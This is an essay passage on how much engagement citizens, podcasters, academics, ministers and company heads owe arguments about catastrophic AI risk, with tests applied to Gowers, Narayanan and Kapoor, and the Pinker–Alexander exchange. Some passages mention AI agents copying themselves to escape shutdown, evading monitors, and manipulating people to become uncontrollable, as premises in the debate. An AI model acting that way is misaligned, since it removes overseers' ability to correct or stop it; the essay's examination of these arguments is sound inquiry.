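Suppose the nurse works nights and has two children. During a quiet break, she reads an article that explains the dispute and quotes both sides fairly. A week later, a colleague posts in the ward's group chat that scientists have proved AI will kill everyone by 2036. The nurse doesn't know whether AI is dangerous, but she knows experts disagree, so she doesn't forward the message. At the next election, she votes for the candidate with the best plan for hospital staffing. She has met her duty as a citizen, and nobody is entitled to criticize her for not giving up sleep to read Carlsmith.

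If her hospital then introduces an AI agent that orders medicines, her job obliges her to learn how the agent fails and how to overrule it.

The retired engineer spent forty years designing bridges and now has a podcast with 200,000 listeners. He plans an episode on why fears about AI are nonsense. Without the podcast, he would owe the same hour of reading as the nurse, though he would have less excuse for skipping it. He owes more than an hour for this episode because his listeners trust him as an engineer, and designing bridges taught him a lot about safety margins but very little about what goals a trained AI system might have.

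Twenty hours would let the host read able writers on both sides, judge each premise and interview someone who disagrees with him. That is about a third of a second of study per listener, far less than each would need to check the subject alone. He may still dismiss the arguments afterwards and say so on air, as long as he gives his reasons and answers the best replies. If he doesn't want to spend the time, he can cover another subject.

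Winokur argues that people can become better inquirers by watching a somewhat more skilful novice tackle a real question, especially if the novice thinks aloud. So another option is for the engineer to record himself working through the arguments over several episodes, including where he gets stuck or changes his mind. Winokur adds that the inquiry is more useful to others if the question is open for the inquirer too. If the engineer has already decided what the last episode will conclude, he should tell his listeners that he is arguing for one side.

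## Judging whether someone has engaged

The podcaster's listeners can't see whether he spent twenty hours reading before he called fears about AI nonsense. The hours would prove little anyway, since a person can read for a month and still misunderstand the other side. It is easier to judge him by what he can say afterwards, using four tests:

1. He can state the argument for catastrophic AI risk in terms that its defenders accept.
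2. He says which premise he rejects.
3. He knows the standard reply to his own objection.
4. He says what would change his mind.

A listener can apply the first test by comparing the critic's summary with one that defenders wrote. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. A published summary is a fairer standard than a defender's approval, because people rarely like a summary that comes just before a criticism.

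The second test separates people who reject the argument from people who care more about something else. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) writes that he is less worried about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. That ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't show which premise of the argument he rejects, if any.

A good answer to the fourth test describes something that could happen before a catastrophe. "I'll believe it when an AI kills a million people" is honest, but that evidence would come too late to help anyone. The podcaster might instead say he would start to worry if agents kept evading their monitors after companies had trained them not to.

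An adviser or an AI model can write good answers for someone who doesn't understand them, so it is best to ask in conversation and follow up. With a company head, it also makes sense to check whether the company's decisions fit the answers.

### Gowers and the subject he avoided

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, describes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) how he came to study a subject he had been avoiding. Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, received the same medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman, but he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and he decided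 he should think harder about the question.

Part of him had resisted doing so. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. For a similar reason, he had never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He went on eating meat with only slight discomfort.

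Gowers had also been relying on objections without knowing how others had answered them. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Gowers's main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The recording never appeared, and he thinks his arguments were probably too elementary to interest Yudkowsky. In autumn 2026 a colleague gave him the book at a conference dinner. He had also been avoiding the book, but he read it within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He is still far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

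Gowers's reluctance did little harm, because nobody was relying on him to know about AI. If the head of an AI company were equally reluctant, that would be close to the deliberate blindness that the American Bar Association treats as knowledge. Gowers's fear also depended on the assumption that reading would lead to belief, but so far it has left him unsure.

### How many layers to reach

Gowers pictures a big dispute as a series of layers. The first layer contains the arguments that come to mind when you first think about the subject, the second contains the common replies to them, the third contains answers to those replies, and so on. He finds it disheartening when someone who denies climate change uses a first-layer argument whose answer anyone could find in two seconds, and he realised he had been doing much the same with AI.

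Swoboda and colleagues analyse a popular objection, the Argument from Human Frailty, that runs to at least four layers:

1. AI is dangerous only because people are careless, foolish or malicious. If we guard against those failings, which we have reason to do anyway, we needn't spend much on studying AI takeovers.
2. A danger could arise without any such failing. Several research groups might each produce a harmless advance, and the advances might be dangerous in combination.
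3. Combining them without checking is itself a human failing, and so is not talking to the other groups.
4. If everything of that kind counts as a failing, the objection amounts to saying that we can avoid disasters by not making mistakes. To learn which mistakes matter, somebody has to study AI takeovers, which the objection was supposed to make unnecessary.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the objection contains an important truth about preventing harm but doesn't show that research on takeovers is unnecessary. Someone who has followed the argument this far can still think such research gets too much money, but would have to argue about how much it should get.

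A first-layer objection can be correct, and a reply can be bad. But a person who has never heard the reply can't tell whether the objection survives it. How far someone has to go depends on the grade of engagement their role requires:

| Person | Grade | What others may ask of them | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen with no special influence | Awareness | To know that informed people disagree, and roughly why | The first, and knowing that replies exist |
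| General reporter | Statement | To state the premises fairly and say which ones critics reject | The first, and knowing whom to ring about the second |
| Student, academic or ordinary legislator | Replies | Also to give the standard reply to their own objection | The second |
| Safety researcher or columnist | Assessment | Also to say what would change their mind | At least the third, on every premise |
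| Company head or minister | Answer | Also to give public reasons and act on them | Until the two sides disagree only about evidence that nobody has yet |

If the nurse tells a friend that someone could surely just switch a dangerous AI off, she is making a first-layer objection, and nobody is entitled to scold her for it. A minister who says the same to a parliamentary committee should know that a capable agent might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

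### Rejecting the argument and passing

The same objection can show engagement from one person and not from another, depending on what each knows about it. In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised nearly the same doubt as Gowers. He had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and accepted that an AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but he questioned whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Unlike Gowers in January 2025, he reported the reply that we can reason this way even if an AI has no wants of its own, as with Russell's coffee machine.

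The philosopher Maarten Boudry has gone further into the debate. He and Simon Friederich published a sceptical argument about how AI systems might evolve, and three biologists and AI scholars criticised it in a scientific journal. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that he answered them on his blog and then sent the journal a shorter version. He still thinks that AI wants "nothing much", but he has clearly engaged with the criticism.

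The fullest example of informed rejection is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without anyone needing to treat them as a separate species. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They contrast their view with the idea of AI as a potential superintelligence, and include a diagram of how each side thinks greater capability might lead to loss of control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish thinks this diagram captures the central disagreement.

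It is also clear which premises they doubt. According to AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they hold that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can sufficiently reduce the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. The first two claims are about capability and the last is about loss of control. The AI Futures Project disputes all three, but its members have debated both men and thanked them for "putting so much effort into engaging with us". This praise is good evidence that the two men have engaged, because opponents would be the first to notice if someone misrepresented their arguments.

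Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for superintelligence now. In a passage Jotwell quotes, they write that if it arrives, people will then be better able to prepare for what comes next. The standard reply, which Swoboda and colleagues mention, is that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this assumes a sudden leap, which they reject, and that a slower change would give people time to correct mistakes. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. So the dispute depends largely on the speed of change, which people can measure.

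In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) comes close to saying what would change his mind. He told a machine learning conference in July that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). His answer would be more useful if he said how large a speed-up would count as a discontinuity. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports METR's later finding that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI itself. A critic could reasonably ask Narayanan whether that is the start of a discontinuity or ordinary automation.

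Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism, which he calls responsible because it takes account of how fast AI is improving. But he knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, so he thinks sceptics have to admit that the other side might be right.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger who had defended AI companies' warnings against charges of self-interest, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate about AI. He said Pinker had called worried people paranoid and preposterous often enough. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and denied attacking Alexander personally, but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous.

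Pinker's letter gave four arguments, one of them against the capability premise. He thinks people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans and finally an omniscient machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

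Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quoted this argument in full and replied that he needs only common sense. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect that just before the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together in people, rats and other animals, and that the AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

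Alexander has the better case on whether AI will keep improving. By his account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would still fail at simple sums about trophies on a table, and in 2023 doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Since then, AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But abilities can be correlated and still be uneven. A system might surpass every mathematician and still have to wait weeks for the result of a biology experiment. Pinker's point about observation is therefore a reasonable objection to the idea that AI could overpower people very quickly, but it gives little reason to think AI won't surpass them.

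Pinker passes the second test, because he clearly disputes the capability premise and has gone several rounds with people who know the replies. He does less well on the first test. Alexander's argument requires a system more capable than people, not an omniscient one. In an earlier exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker also wrote of imagining that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he didn't seem to know about instrumental convergence, a premise that doesn't require any lust for power. So someone can engage well with one premise and poorly with another. Given his record of predictions, Pinker could do best on the fourth test by naming in advance an ability that would change his mind if AI acquired it.

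On 23 November Pinker replied again, this time at great length. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". To answer this criticism, Alexander would need to give a probability for each premise and say what would lower it.

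Alexander also called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable and said he would enjoy watching him squirm on stage. This was unkind, but it wasn't a failure to engage, because Alexander set out to answer the arguments first. Robbins notes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

### Signs of failure and their lookalikes

Attacking people's motives is the most common way to avoid engaging with their arguments. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, writes of AI catastrophe that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. The other side can attack motives too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who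 warn about AI, though he grants that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Since both sides can be accused of bad motives, such accusations don't show which view is right.

Someone can mention motives and still have engaged, as long as they also have something to say about the argument itself. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that company leaders have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but they also warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

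Citing credentials is a similar way of avoiding the argument. A professor who says "I've worked on AI for thirty years and this is nonsense" hasn't said which premise is wrong, and Field found that most AI experts barely knew the term instrumental convergence. Conversely, Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Track records matter, but on AI's capabilities they don't favour the doubters. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one in July 2025.

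Some people endorse the warnings without being able to explain them. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, Oliver (2026) says that he is no expert, that very serious people insist the danger is real, and that he has no choice but to believe them. He could also suspend judgement, because other serious people disagree. But he is honest about relying on others, so his position counts as deference. That is often all a citizen owes, though a minister who said the same would be failing in their duty.

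Silence is the hardest sign to interpret. Oliver noticed that people in London weren't panicking but were reading books and looking at their phones. Some of them may never have heard the argument, while others may have studied it and found it weak, or may think they don't know enough to speak. An employee may be silent because of a contract. Silence alone doesn't show that someone has failed to engage, so it makes sense to ask them. The exception is someone whose role requires a public answer, such as the head of an AI company.

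### The same tests for people who accept the risk

A person who accepts the argument should be able to state the best objection in terms that critics accept, explain how critics would answer their reply to it, name the premise they are least sure of, and say what would lower their estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) remark in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another, which applies to both sides.

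Alexander may once have failed the first of these tests. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen called Alexander's account of Cowen's views on AI a "gross misrepresentation", complaining that it left out his points that AI development was happening anyway and that China mattered. People often feel misrepresented by their critics, so the complaint doesn't settle the question, but readers can compare the two pieces to see whether those points are missing.

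Katja Grace, who led the 2023 AI Impacts survey, passes more clearly. She works on AI risk and takes it seriously, and in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* she set out the case and then the arguments against it. She also gave a talk, *Will AI end everything?*, about how she reaches her own estimate. Listeners most often said it made them feel they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring. That is encouraging, but the four tests would show how many of them actually can.

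An ordinary person can do well on these tests without special training. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the concern about superintelligent AI but doubts one step in the argument. He asks why such a system would exterminate people, even if it saw them as a threat, when it could negotiate, manipulate them, make itself impossible to control, or leave Earth for the far greater resources of space. Identifying the exact step he doubts is more than a citizen is obliged to do. The standard reply is that several of his alternatives are catastrophes too, since a machine that manipulates everyone and can't be controlled has ended human control without killing anybody. He could answer that people might live well under such a machine, and the dispute would then be about what counts as a catastrophe.
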